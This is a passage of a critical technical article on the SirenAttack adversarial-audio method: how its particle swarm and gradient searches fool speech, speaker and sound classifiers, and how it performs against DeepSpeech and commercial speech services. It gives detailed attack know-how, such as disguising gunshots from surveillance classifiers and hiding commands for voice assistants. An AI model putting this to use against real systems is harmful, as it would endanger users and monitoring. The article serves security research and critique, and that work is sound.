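# SirenAttack: adversarial audio against speech, speaker and sound recognition systems

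## What SirenAttack is and which systems it set out to fool

SirenAttack is a method for making adversarial audio, which is a recording altered slightly so that a neural network misinterprets it while people hear it much as before. It targets programs that turn speech into text, recognise speakers by voice, or label sounds such as gunshots or barking. One target is DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network that Baidu designed and for which Mozilla wrote an open-source version. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribes the original clip as "follow the instructions here" and the clip with added noise as "read last sms from boss". Du, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *SirenAttack*, note that an attacker could use such a clip to access someone's private messages through a voice assistant.

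Three of the six authors, Tianyu Du, Shouling Ji and Jinfeng Li, worked at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. Qinchen Gu and Raheem Beyah were at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Ting Wang was at Lehigh University and later Pennsylvania State University. Ji directs Zhejiang's Network System Security and Privacy lab (NESA), which lists "AI and Security" as one of its four research areas. Du, Ji, Li and Wang also worked on TextBugger, an adversarial attack on programs that process text.

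SirenAttack appeared as a preprint in January 2019, as a poster at that year's Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), and as a full paper in October 2020 at AsiaCCS, a computer security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. Only the preprint includes an experiment in which Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) altered music clips so that two networks assigned them to the wrong genre, which worked about 90% of the time. The imagined attacker was a competitor who wants to spoil a music service's recommendations. The main results for the other tasks are the same in both versions, so the evidence in the 2020 paper dates from January 2019 or earlier.

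### Transcribers and classifiers

The systems under attack are either transcribers, which produce text of any length, or classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Both usually start by dropping stretches of near-silence, cutting the waveform into short frames and computing a compact description of the frequencies in each frame. A neural network then takes those descriptions as input.

A classifier assigns a confidence to every label on its list and outputs the label with the highest. Du and colleagues attacked classifiers for ten spoken words ("yes", "no", "stop", "go" and so on), for ten speakers, and for everyday sounds. They also used speech synthesis to build a set of eleven longer commands, among them "open the front door" and "restart the phone". The classifier treats each command as one of eleven labels and doesn't spell it out, so making it output "open the front door"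 is much easier than making a transcriber do so. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, put the number of possible outputs of a speech-to-text system in the millions, compared with tens or hundreds of classes for a typical image classifier.

DeepSpeech processes 50 frames per second of audio. For each frame, it assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. Training such a network is difficult because the training data pair each recording with a sentence but don't show when each letter occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) addresses this by accepting any frame-by-frame string that collapses to the right sentence. Collapsing a string means merging repeated neighbouring symbols and then deleting the blanks. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, give the example aab--b,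 with dashes for blanks, which collapses to "abb" because the blanks keep the two b's from merging.

The probability of a phrase follows from this rule. For each string that collapses to the phrase, multiply the probabilities of its symbols, one per frame; then add up the products. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total:

CTC loss = −log Pr(phrase | audio)

Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. The strings aa, a- and -a all collapse to "a". Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, which add up to 0.84, so the loss for "a" is about 0.17. A less likely phrase has a higher loss.

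Engineers train a network by adjusting it to lower the loss for the correct sentence, whereas an attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the sound to lower the loss for a sentence they chose. The loss can fall before the transcription changes, so the attacker can tell that an adjustment is helping. Du and colleagues treat a classifier as a transcriber with only one frame, so they can use much the same search on both.

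### What the attacker wants and knows

Suppose a model f gives a recording x its correct output y. The attacker looks for a recording x_adv that people can hardly tell from x but for which f(x_adv) = t, a different output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses t in advance. An untargeted attack only has to cause an error, which is often of little use against a transcriber. Carlini and Wagner observe, for example, that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" hardly helps an adversary. SirenAttack can do either, but the experiments concentrate on targeted attacks.

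Du and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech in a white-box setting, where the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the loss. They attacked the classifiers in a black-box setting, where the attacker can only submit audio and read the output.

"Black-box" is a generous term here, because the attacker sees the system's confidence for every class. The researchers defend this assumption by noting that many commercial machine-learning services report such confidences. But the transcription services they tested, including Google's, Microsoft's and IBM's, returned only the final text, and the researchers thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to attack them directly with imperceptible noise. They relied instead on transfer, where audio made to fool one model also fools another.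 They made clips to fool their own single-word classifier, then submitted them to the services. In all these tests, they fed the altered files directly into the software, without using a loudspeaker or microphone.

The paper measures how much noise an attack adds by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_x / P_δ)

P_x is the power of the original recording and P_δ the power of the added noise, so a higher SNR means fainter noise. On clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of read speech, the average SNR was 18.72 dB, which means the noise had about 1.3% of the signal's power. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the noise had about 11.6% of the signal's amplitude. Du and colleagues describe this as "less than 2% distortion", which is true only of power.

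The SirenAttack paper also cites a music-industry guideline that noise must be at least 20 dB below the signal to be imperceptible. The attack's average does not meet this guideline, but the paper argues that some noise is tolerable as long as human perception does not suffer. That is a looser standard than the abstract's claim that the altered clips are "indistinguishable from their benign counterparts", because a listener may well notice a hiss and still hear the right word.

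### Audio attacks before SirenAttack

The earliest attack that Du and colleagues wanted to improve on was *Hidden Voice Commands*, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2016. It produced noises that people cannot understand but that speech recognisers accept as commands. Song and Mittal (2017) object in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that the device's owner still hears a strange sound and may grow suspicious. Du and colleagues add that the attack targeted an older generation of statistical recognisers, not the end-to-end neural networks that have since replaced many of them.

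*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) put a voice command on an ultrasonic carrier, too high for people to hear. A microphone's electronics are slightly nonlinear, so they create new frequencies from those that come in, and the original command reappears inside the device. Song and Mittal used the same effect and reported 100% success against an Android phone at three metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at two. These attacks work through the air, which SirenAttack does not attempt. But they exploit the microphone rather than weaknesses in the neural network, and Du and colleagues point out that a microphone built to suppress ultrasound would stop them.

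*Houdini* (Cisse, Adi and colleagues, 2017) was closer to what SirenAttack does. Attackers usually make adversarial examples by following a gradient, but speech recognition is scored by counting wrong words, and that count gives no straightforward gradient, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains. *Houdini* introduced a substitute loss that does. The researchers made altered clips using their own model and played them to an Android phone running Google Voice, which got the original clips almost entirely right and largely failed on the altered ones. The attack transferred over the air to a commercial product, but it was untargeted. When *Houdini* aimed at a particular phrase, the phrase had to sound similar to the original.

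Carlini and Wagner removed that restriction in January 2018. They worked out how to pass gradients back through all of DeepSpeech, including the step that computes frequencies, to the individual samples of the waveform. With full knowledge of the model, they could make it transcribe speech, or even classical music, as any phrase they chose. They tried ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 Common Voice clips and succeeded every time. On average, the noise peaked 31 dB below the peak of the original audio, a figure that isn't directly comparable to an SNR because it compares only peaks. Their clips stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

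Du and colleagues mainly criticize Carlini and Wagner's attack for being slow. They write that it takes more than an hour per clip and is "very inefficient". Carlini and Wagner do report a time of about one hour on a single graphics card, but they also report making ten clips at once, which cut the time to a few minutes each, with some individual fine-tuning afterwards. SirenAttack took 26 minutes per Common Voice clip on the same model of card, so it is faster only when Carlini and Wagner's clips are made one at a time. In one comparison, the SirenAttack preprint attributes the rival gradient method to Carlini and Wagner, while the AsiaCCS version gives the same figures but attributes the method to Dan Iter, Jade Huang and Mike Jermann.

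Those three had written an attack in 2017. It altered the frequency features and rebuilt the sound from them, and Du and colleagues say the rebuilt speech sounds strange. They also mention two other attacks. Yuan Gong and Christian Poellabauer made a network fail to recognise speakers, but without steering it to a chosen identity. CommanderSong, by Xuejing Yuan and colleagues (2018), hid voice commands in songs and worked over the air. Du and colleagues criticise it because simple processing of the incoming audio can defeat it. The same criticism would apply to SirenAttack, since their paper reports that smoothing or downsampling the audio blocks most of its clips.

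### The black-box attacks the paper leaves out

In January 2018, before the SirenAttack preprint appeared, *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) presented a targeted attack that used no gradients. The introduction to the AsiaCCS paper is therefore wrong to describe the recent methods for making adversarial audio as "all based on the gradient information". A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), credits Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava with the first attack on speech recognition by genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm repeatedly scores altered copies of a clip by the model's confidence in the wanted label, mixes the better ones and adds random changes.

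Alzantot and colleagues used a set-up very close to SirenAttack's black-box test on single words. It had the same public collection of spoken words, the same ten words as labels, the same type of small convolutional network and the same assumption that the attacker sees a score for every label. They took 500 clips and aimed each at the nine other words. The attack succeeded 87% of the time, with a median of 37 seconds per clip. When 23 listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. By September 2018, *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) had used Alzantot and colleagues' attack to generate 1,800 clips for testing detectors.

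In May 2018, Taori and colleagues extended the idea from classifiers to a transcriber, DeepSpeech. They attacked it without its gradients, using the CTC loss to score each candidate. Once the transcription was within two characters of the target, they switched from the genetic algorithm to estimating the gradient, changing 100 randomly chosen audio samples at a time and measuring the effect on the loss. They gave each of 100 clips a random two-word target. The attack produced the exact target for 35 clips, and the final transcriptions differed from their targets by 2.3 characters on average. The attack still needed the character scores that DeepSpeech computes internally, which a commercial service would not normally reveal. Even so, this is a harder problem than any that Du and colleagues tackled without gradients in SirenAttack, because they ran their black-box attack only on classifiers.

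Neither version of the SirenAttack paper cites either work, yet both call it "the first systematical study" of how to make adversarial audio for a range of acoustic systems. The claim is reasonable if "systematical" means broad. The earlier attacks each dealt with one task and usually one or two models, whereas Du and colleagues tested DeepSpeech, seven networks for recognizing spoken words, six of the same designs for recognizing speakers, and three models for recognizing everyday sounds. The claim does not apply to the black-box method, because targeted attacks that search without gradients had been public for a year when the preprint appeared. SirenAttack changed the search procedure, replacing the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimization.

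## How the attack finds its noise

Let δ be the noise, a list with one number for each sample of the recording x. The attacker needs a δ for which f(x + δ) = t and x + δ still sounds like x. At 16,000 samples per second, the attacker must choose 80,000 numbers for a five-second clip.

A program can check the model's output by running the model, but it can't check how the clip sounds to a person, so SirenAttack limits or penalises the size of the noise instead. Size only approximates how noticeable the noise is, because the same hiss is easier to hear in a pause than under a loud vowel.

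The condition f(x + δ) = t is also a poor guide for a search, because it stays false until the attack succeeds. SirenAttack therefore minimises a score that can fall gradually as the output gets closer to the target. The white-box and black-box versions use different scores, but both search with particle swarm optimization (PSO), which Russell Eberhart and James Kennedy published in 1995.

### Particle swarm optimization

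PSO imitates a flock of birds looking for food. In SirenAttack, each "particle" is one candidate for the noise, which for a one-second clip is a list of 16,000 numbers. The attack starts with 25 particles of random noise. It adds each one to the recording, runs the model on the 25 resulting clips and scores them, where lower is better. It then moves every particle and scores the new clips.

For each particle, the algorithm stores the current position p, the velocity v and the best-scoring position that the particle has reached so far, p_best. It also stores the best position that any particle has reached, g_best. On their NDSS poster, Du and colleagues give two update rules, which in this notation are:

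new v = w·v + c₁·r₁·(p_best − p) + c₂·r₂·(g_best − p)

new p = p + new v

The first term keeps the particle moving in its previous direction, the second pulls it towards its own best position, and the third pulls it towards the swarm's best. Du and colleagues set both c₁ and c₂ to 1.4961. The random numbers r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1, vary the strength of the two pulls.

Take a single audio sample, with invented numbers. A particle currently adds 100 to this sample, and its last move was +20. Its own best position added 160, while the swarm's best adds −40. Let w = 0.9, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.8. Then:

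new v = 0.9 × 20 + 1.4961 × 0.5 × (160 − 100) + 1.4961 × 0.8 × (−40 − 100)

= 18 + 44.9 − 167.6 = −104.7

new p = 100 − 104.7 = −4.7

The particle now adds −4.7 to this sample. The algorithm updates all the other samples the same way, then runs the model on the new clip. If the score beats the particle's previous best, the new position becomes p_best. It also becomes g_best if the score is the best so far from any particle.

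The weight w starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.1 by the end of a run. In the example, the particle keeps 18 of its earlier velocity of 20 at a weight of 0.9, but would keep only 2 at 0.1. Particles therefore range widely at first and later settle near the best positions they have found. These steps use no gradient, whereas FAKEBOB, the attack in *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), estimates one from the model's scores.

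### Carrying the best particle forward

A run of PSO lasts at most 30 iterations. By the end, the particles tend to cluster around g_best, so more iterations would mostly search the same small region. Du and colleagues then start a new run and include the best particle from the previous one among its starting positions, or "seeds". They present this as their modification to standard PSO.

The SirenAttack paper does not explain where the other 24 seeds come from. Presumably the algorithm draws new random noise for them. Each run then searches widely again while keeping the best noise found so far, so the best score can't get worse from one run to the next.

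### The white-box version: a swarm, then a gradient

Against DeepSpeech, the score is the CTC loss for the attacker's phrase, which falls as the phrase becomes more probable. If any particle makes DeepSpeech output the phrase, the attack stops. Otherwise, the runs continue until progress slows. The swarm phase ends when the standard deviation of the best loss from each of the last five runs drops below 2.

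Suppose the best losses in five successive runs are 120, 105, 90, 78 and 70. Their standard deviation is about 18, so the swarm continues. If later runs give 61, 60, 59, 58.5 and 58, the standard deviation is about 1.1 and the swarm stops. The loss is still far from zero, and DeepSpeech may still output the wrong sentence. Du and colleagues call the best particle a "coarse-grained noise", written δ′.

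The gradient phase starts from δ′ and adjusts it to minimise:

CTC loss(x + δ′, t) + λ·|δ′|²

The second term penalizes noise size, measured as the sum of the squares of all the numbers in δ′. Doubling the noise at every sample would quadruple the penalty. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about quiet noise compared with getting the right phrase. The paper's list of settings includes a learning rate of 1 for this phase but no value for λ. In the preprint, Du and colleagues call the method stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that lowers the loss. The phase ends when DeepSpeech outputs the target or the attack reaches its step limit. For an untargeted attack, the same method can raise the loss for the correct sentence instead of lowering it for a chosen one.

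Du and colleagues also tried an improved version that adds noise only where a voice-activity detector finds speech. This leaves fewer samples to alter and keeps the pauses free of noise. In one of their examples, almost a third of the recording contained no active speech.

SirenAttack uses a swarm even when the gradient is available, which Du and colleagues explain only by "effectiveness and efficiency". One plausible reason is that gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and can get stuck in a dip, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but the transcription is still not what the attacker wants. A swarm compares points that are far apart and can jump over the ridges between dips, so it may find a better starting point for gradient descent.

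The swarm phase may not help much. Twenty-five particles cover very little of a space with 80,000 dimensions, whereas a single gradient calculation gives a useful direction for every sample at once. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack also reached all its targets without a swarm, so the swarm phase can save time or reduce the noise but has little room to raise the success rate. Its five runs of 30 iterations with 25 particles also require 3,750 evaluations of DeepSpeech before the gradient phase can begin.

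### The black-box version: closing the gap between labels

Without gradients, the attack can't refine a coarse noise, so the swarm has to find noise that works by itself. It continues until a particle succeeds or the attack reaches its limit on runs. The score also changes. For a classifier, let O_j be the confidence that the model gives to label j when it processes x plus the particle's noise. Du and colleagues tried several scores and found this one the most effective:

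g = max( max over j ≠ t of O_j − O_t, κ )

The inner part takes the highest confidence among all labels except the target and subtracts the target's confidence. This gap is positive until the target has the highest confidence, when it becomes negative. The outer maximum stops the score from falling below κ, which Du and colleagues set to 0. In the preprint, they trace the formula to ZOO, a 2017 black-box attack on neural networks.

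Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a recording of "yes" as "no", and three particles give these invented confidences. The other seven labels share the remaining confidence.

| Particle | "yes" | "no" | "go" | Score g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22 |

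Particle B has the lowest score, so its position becomes g_best and attracts the others. Particle C has reduced the confidence in "yes" more than B has, but this doesn't help the attacker much because the model now gives "go" the highest confidence. Similarly, when Du and colleagues turned "restart the phone" into "flashlight on" in their experiments, the model's output first changed to "clear notification".

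Suppose a later position gives "no" 0.44 and "yes" 0.38. The gap is −0.06 and the score is 0. The model outputs "no", so the attack has narrowly succeeded.

A negative κ is meant to produce a more confident error. With κ = −0.3, the score could keep falling until "no" led by 0.3. The narrow success would score −0.06. A clip with "no" at 0.65 and "yes" at 0.25 would have a gap of −0.40 but score −0.3, the minimum, so the swarm search would rank it as the better clip.

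However, changing κ alone would not affect the algorithm as printed, because it stops as soon as any particle produces the target. Until then, every gap is positive, so the score is the same for κ = 0 and κ = −0.3. To get a more confident error, the attacker would also have to let the search continue until the score reached κ.

The score doesn't penalize loud noise, so two particles that produce the same gap score equally even if one is louder. Only a fixed bound keeps the noise small. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the black-box version is slower than the white-box version and adds more noise, which they attribute to its lack of loss and gradient information. The missing penalty may be another reason for the extra noise.

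### Settings and the number of queries

Du and colleagues used 25 particles, at most 30 iterations per run and at most 300 runs, which they call epochs. They set the noise bound to 800 after trying values from 100 to 1,000 on one of the single-word classifiers. A higher bound generally raised the success rate, for example from 82% at a bound of 100 to 90% at 1,000 with a limit of 100 runs. But it also makes people more likely to notice the noise. The attack was fastest at a bound of 800, whether the limit was 100, 200 or 300 runs.

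SirenAttack doesn't state the unit of its noise bound of 800. If it refers to 16-bit audio, whose samples run from −32,768 to 32,767, the bound is about 2.4% of the largest possible value. The bound is the same for loud and quiet recordings, so noise at the limit is more noticeable in quiet ones.

These settings limit the number of queries, or clips submitted to the model. With one query per particle per iteration, a run takes up to 25 × 30 = 750 queries, and 300 runs take up to 225,000. A successful attempt stops early, but a failed one uses all 225,000. At one query per second, that would take about 2.6 days.

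SirenAttack reports how many seconds the attack took but not how many queries, which matter more to someone attacking a remote service that charges for each request or limits their number. The number of queries can only be estimated from a remark that turning "yes" into "stop" can take 10 iterations, while turning "stop" into "yes" takes 160. These figures correspond to about 250 and 4,000 queries if an iteration is one movement of the swarm, or to as many as 7,500 and 120,000 if it is a whole run. The second reading may be right, because the paper elsewhere calls the limit of 300 runs "the epoch_max iterations".

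### Errors in the printed algorithms

SirenAttack would not work if programmed exactly as printed, because its loop conditions are reversed. In the white-box algorithm, the swarm phase repeats while the standard deviation is at or below the threshold ε, which is 2, although according to the text it should stop once the standard deviation falls below that threshold. The gradient phase repeats while the attack has reached its limit or the model already outputs the target, so it would skip the clips that still need work. The black-box loop has the same kind of error and would never start.

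All three conditions in the AsiaCCS version make sense if "while" is read as "until", which agrees with the text. The preprint gives a different condition for the gradient phase, which continues while the number of steps is within the limit *or* the output is not the target. The "or" should be "and", because with "or" the loop would continue past the limit if the attack kept failing, and up to the limit even after it had succeeded.

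The white-box algorithm has another gap in both versions. It does not calculate the standard deviation until the epoch counter reaches five, but nothing in the swarm phase increases the counter. The obvious fix is to add one to the counter after each swarm run, but it is still unclear whether the limit of 300 would then cover both swarm runs and gradient steps or only the gradient steps. These look like mistakes in the write-up rather than in the program, since the printed loops could not have produced the reported results.

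### Why the attack needs confidence scores

The black-box version depends on seeing the model's confidences. In the example above, a service that returned only the winning label would return "yes" for particles A and B and "go" for C. The attacker could not tell that B is much closer to "no" than A is. Every particle would look equally bad until one happened to succeed, so the swarm's search would be random.

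The formula uses only the target's confidence and the highest of the others, so a service that returned confidences for just its top few labels would provide enough information whenever the target was among them. If the service returns every confidence, the attack is guaranteed a usable score from the first query.

The swarm phase of the white-box attack could also run without gradients against a speech-to-text system if the attacker could see the system's character probabilities, as in Taori and colleagues' attack. If the attacker can see only the finished text, SirenAttack has no objective to minimise.

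## What the authors' experiments found

### DeepSpeech

For the white-box test, Du and colleagues drew 200 clips at random from Common Voice and the VCTK Corpus, which contains recordings by 109 native English speakers with various accents. They chose the targets at random from a list of Google Now voice commands, such as "turn on flashlight" and "what is my schedule for tomorrow". The attack succeeded on every clip.

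| Clips | Success rate | Average SNR | Average time | SNR with noise only during speech | Time with noise only during speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 100% | 18.72 dB | 1,560 s | 20.01 dB | 1,202 s |
| VCTK | 100% | 16.54 dB | 1,897 s | 18.34 dB | 1,614 s |

Adding noise only where there is speech cut the time by 23% on Common Voice and 15% on VCTK. It also raised the SNR by 1.3 and 1.8 dB, but the noise during speech may be as loud as before. If a third of a recording is pauses, removing the noise from them cuts the total noise power by a third, which alone raises the SNR by 1.8 dB. Listeners may still benefit more than the SNR gains indicate, because hiss is easiest to hear in a pause.

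The phrase lengths favoured the attacker, as the original sentences averaged 12 to 13 words and the targets fewer than five. Carlini and Wagner had observed that longer originals are easier to alter, and that each extra character in the target adds about 0.1 dB of distortion. Du and colleagues found that longer utterances also take more time to alter. "Follow the instructions here" took 11 minutes, while a 20-word sentence took 38.

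SirenAttack succeeded on all 200 clips, which is good evidence that an attacker with full knowledge of DeepSpeech can nearly always succeed. Carlini and Wagner had already succeeded on all 1,000 of their combinations of clip and phrase, so the result doesn't show that SirenAttack is better than their earlier attack.

### Is the swarm faster than a gradient alone?

Du and colleagues argue that SirenAttack is more efficient than a pure gradient method because it needs fewer iterations. On Common Voice, SirenAttack had succeeded on every clip by iteration 79, and the gradient method by iteration 94. The gradient method first succeeded sooner, but its success rate then rose more slowly.

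Du and colleagues name one rival attack in the preprint and a different one in the final paper, so it is unclear which they tested. They report neither its running time nor the amount of noise it added.

The two methods also differ in how much computation each iteration takes. A gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. One movement of the swarm takes 25 forward passes, and a whole run takes up to 750. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), which tests SirenAttack among other attacks, equates each "epoch" with a whole run.

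The reported times also suggest that SirenAttack takes much longer per counted iteration. If the average clip took 1,560 seconds and no clip needed more than 79 iterations, each iteration took about 20 seconds or more on average. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 gradient steps, so their hour per clip comes to roughly 0.7 seconds per step if they used them all. Either SirenAttack's count includes swarm iterations that take far longer than a gradient step, or it leaves out the swarm phase. In both cases, finishing 15 iterations earlier does not show that SirenAttack is faster.

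Comparing SirenAttack's 26 minutes with Carlini and Wagner's hour is also misleading, because the two attacks stop at different points. SirenAttack stops as soon as DeepSpeech outputs the target. Carlini and Wagner's attack continues after that, lowering the permitted noise and starting again until it can no longer find a solution. Much of the hour may have been spent making the noise quieter.

### Spoken words

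The black-box tests covered more systems. The table gives the range of results across the networks that Du and colleagues attacked for each task.

| Task | Networks | Accuracy on clean clips | Success rate | Average SNR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten spoken words | 7 | 90.80–96.10% | 83.60–95.25% | 14.04–22.36 dB | 101–463 s |
| Eleven synthesized commands | 6 | 92.68–96.81% | 89.25–93.75% | 14.77–18.49 dB | 381–603 s |
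| Ten speakers | 6 | 84.28–92.41% | 91.65–99.45% | 15.28–23.12 dB | 376–572 s |
| Sound events | 3 | 81.02–99.95% | 80.00–92.67% | 12.80–21.62 dB | 269–610 s |

The single words came from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings. Du and colleagues took 200 clips of each of ten words and tried to make each network classify every clip as each of the other nine words, for a total of 18,000 attempts per network. The easiest network to attack was a small convolutional network (CNN) that Google's TensorFlow team had already trained. The other six were image-recognition designs that Du and colleagues adapted to sound and trained themselves. The hardest of these to attack, DPN-92, also required the most time and the most noise.

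SirenAttack's 95.25% success rate against the CNN is higher than the 87% that Alzantot and colleagues reached with their genetic algorithm. But SirenAttack was probably allowed to add more noise, so the difference doesn't show that a swarm searches better. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the eight lowest bits of some samples, which limits the change to 255 on the 16-bit scale. SirenAttack's bound was 800, apparently on the same scale. SirenAttack also took an average of 101 seconds per clip, compared with their median of 37 seconds on a different graphics card.

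The attack on the CNN still succeeded 82% of the time with a noise bound of 100, so most clips would have worked with much less noise than the bound of 800 allowed in the main tests. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, describes a peak distortion of 500 as "fairly perceptible". Du and colleagues illustrate how faint their noise is with a clip in which "restart the phone" becomes "open the front door", but they made that clip with the lower bound of 100.

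They also write that the noise in the word and command tests is less than 3%. Noise with 3% of the signal's power gives an SNR of 15.2 dB, and three of the thirteen averages are below that. The lowest, 14.04 dB for DPN-92, corresponds to noise with about 3.9% of the signal's power, or 20% of its amplitude. Some individual clips must be noisier than these averages.

Success also depended on the target word. Against the CNN, the attack could turn any of the other words into "stop" almost every time, in 18 seconds or less on average. "Yes" was harder to reach: the attack turned "off" into "yes" only about 70% of the time, and took an average of 4.4 minutes to turn "on" into "yes". Du and colleagues suggest that the network is more robust for some words than for others. It may also tend to label noisy audio as "stop", but they did not test this with random noise of the same power. Random noise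 could not explain the overall result, though, because the attack steered the same clips to nine different words.

Judging by the timings, Du and colleagues probably use "iteration" to mean a whole run rather than a single movement of the swarm. Turning "stop" into "yes" took 160 iterations and 3.2 minutes, or about 1.2 seconds per iteration. At that rate, the full allowance of 300 runs would take six minutes if an iteration is a run, but three hours if it is a single movement. The slowest pair of words averaged 4.8 minutes, which fits the first reading much better. On that reading, the average attack on the CNN, the easiest network to fool, would take about 84 runs and up to 63,000 queries.

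### Speakers

The 99.45% success rate in the SirenAttack abstract comes from the speaker test and is the highest of the paper's 28 black-box results. The target, ResNet18, was one of the image-recognition designs and identified the right speaker in 86.37% of clean clips.

The recordings came from IEMOCAP, a research collection with five female and five male speakers. Du and colleagues took 100 clips of each speaker and tried to make the networks attribute each clip to each of the other nine speakers. They describe using only ten speakers as a common simplification that makes the networks more accurate.

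This limit also makes the attack easier than breaking into a system that checks a person's identity by voice. *Who is Real Bob?* distinguishes three tasks:

- Closed-set identification always assigns a voice to one of the enrolled speakers, even if it belongs to a stranger.
- Open-set identification also picks the best match, but rejects the voice if the score is below a threshold.
- Speaker verification compares the voice with a single enrolled person and accepts or rejects it.

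For speaker recognition, SirenAttack tested only closed-set identification, in which the network selects the known speaker with the highest score. If the target speaker scores 0.24 and nobody else scores above 0.20, the network selects the target, and the attack stops and counts as a success. A bank that required a score of at least 0.70 would reject the same clip. The attacker would have to continue the search until the clip reached that threshold, which might take more noise or fail altogether.

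The starting recordings were also of people the network had been trained to recognize, whereas an intruder would usually be a stranger. The test shows that SirenAttack can make the network misidentify one person on a short list as another, but it did not measure how often the attack would unlock a phone or a bank account.

### Sound events

For everyday sounds, Du and colleagues imagined an attacker trying to hide a dangerous event from an audio surveillance system. They made classifiers label a gunshot as a dog barking, or a siren as street music. For each of three collections, they chose 150 pairs of a threatening sound and a harmless target. With so few pairs, a success rate of 84% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so most differences between models on the same collection could be due to chance.

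The accuracy of two of these models is hard to believe. Du and colleagues report 99.95% and 99.82% on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes. Both models used a type of audio feature that Kumar, Khadkevich and Fügen developed in *Knowledge Transfer from Weakly Labeled Audio using Convolutional Neural Network* (2017), where their best accuracy on ESC-50 was 83.5%. Among the published results Piczak lists in *ESC-50*, the collection's home page, the best for whole clips from 2017 to 2019 is 86.5%. Human listeners scored 81.3%, and a 2023 model still reached only 98.25%.

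The reported scores of 99.95% and 99.82% also don't fit the size of the test set. Du and colleagues kept 10% of the data for testing, which is 200 clips, so a single test can give 99.5% or 100% but nothing in between. One mistake in all 2,000 clips would give 99.95%, which might mean that the score included the training clips. But no whole number of mistakes in 2,000 gives 99.82%.

Overlap between the training and test clips could also inflate the accuracy. Several ESC-50 clips can come from the same original recording, so Piczak divided the collection into five parts and kept such clips in the same part. UrbanSound8K, the second collection, has ten fixed parts for a similar reason. Du and colleagues mention only that they used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If they split the clips at random, the models may have recognised recordings from training.

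This doesn't necessarily inflate the attack's success rate. A network is often more confident about clips it was trained on, which would make them harder to attack. But the reported accuracy can't support the claim that the attack defeats highly accurate sound classifiers.

Du and colleagues write that they attacked models trained on UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes. Yet their examples for AudioSet, the third collection, include the outputs "clock alarm" and "frog", which are labels in ESC-50 but not in UrbanSound8K, so their description of the models must be wrong or incomplete.

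The sound recognition tests also had some of the loudest noise. Attacks on one UrbanSound8K model had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 12.80 dB, which means the noise had about 5% of the signal's power. In one example, getting a gunshot classified as children playing required noise with 7% of the signal's power. Du and colleagues write that people can still hear the gunshot, but their listening study did not include these sounds.

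### Transfer to speech services

Du and colleagues also tested deployed products, which none of the attacks above involved. They took 500 single words that they had altered to fool VGG19, another of the image-recognition designs, and submitted them to six speech-to-text systems.

| System | Success rate | Clips out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sphinx | 39.6% | 198 |
| Wit.ai | 21.2% | 106 |
| IBM Speech-to-Text | 20.4% | 102 |
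| Microsoft Bing Voice | 14.0% | 70 |
| Houndify | 12.8% | 64 |
| Google Cloud Speech | 10.0% | 50 |

The highest rate was against Sphinx, open-source software from Carnegie Mellon University. The rates against the five commercial services ranged from 10% to 21%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are "not very high".

Even these rates may overstate the attack's success, because the researchers don't report how often the systems got the unaltered clips wrong. A one-second word gives a transcriber no context, and some of the words sound alike. The reported successes include "go" transcribed as "no" and "off" as "on", mistakes a service might make without any attack. Others, such as "go" transcribed as "yes", are harder to explain that way. Submitting the original clips, and copies with random noise added, would have separated ordinary mistakes from the attack's effect.

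Du and colleagues also counted near misses as successful transfers, such as "yeah" when the target was "yes" and "alright" when it was "right". On their poster, they list "play" as a success for the target "on", but they moved it to a separate group of other errors in the full paper. They do not report how many successes were exact matches.

The abstract mentions the 99.45% success rate and the commercial services in the same sentence, but the two results involved different clips. The 99.45% comes from speaker recognition, while the clips sent to the services were single words. Du and colleagues report no transfer test for the full commands that worked on DeepSpeech. They suggest that words such as "call" could become dangerous when joined to others, as in "call 911", but did not test this. They also did not run their search against the services themselves. The attack in *ALIF* (2024) later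 did, again using a particle swarm.

Du and colleagues submitted audio files directly instead of playing them through the air. They justify this by pointing to software that screens uploaded audio for forbidden content. That is reasonable for such software, but most of their example commands, such as "clear SMS history from my phone", are for voice assistants, which normally listen through a microphone.

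### What listeners heard

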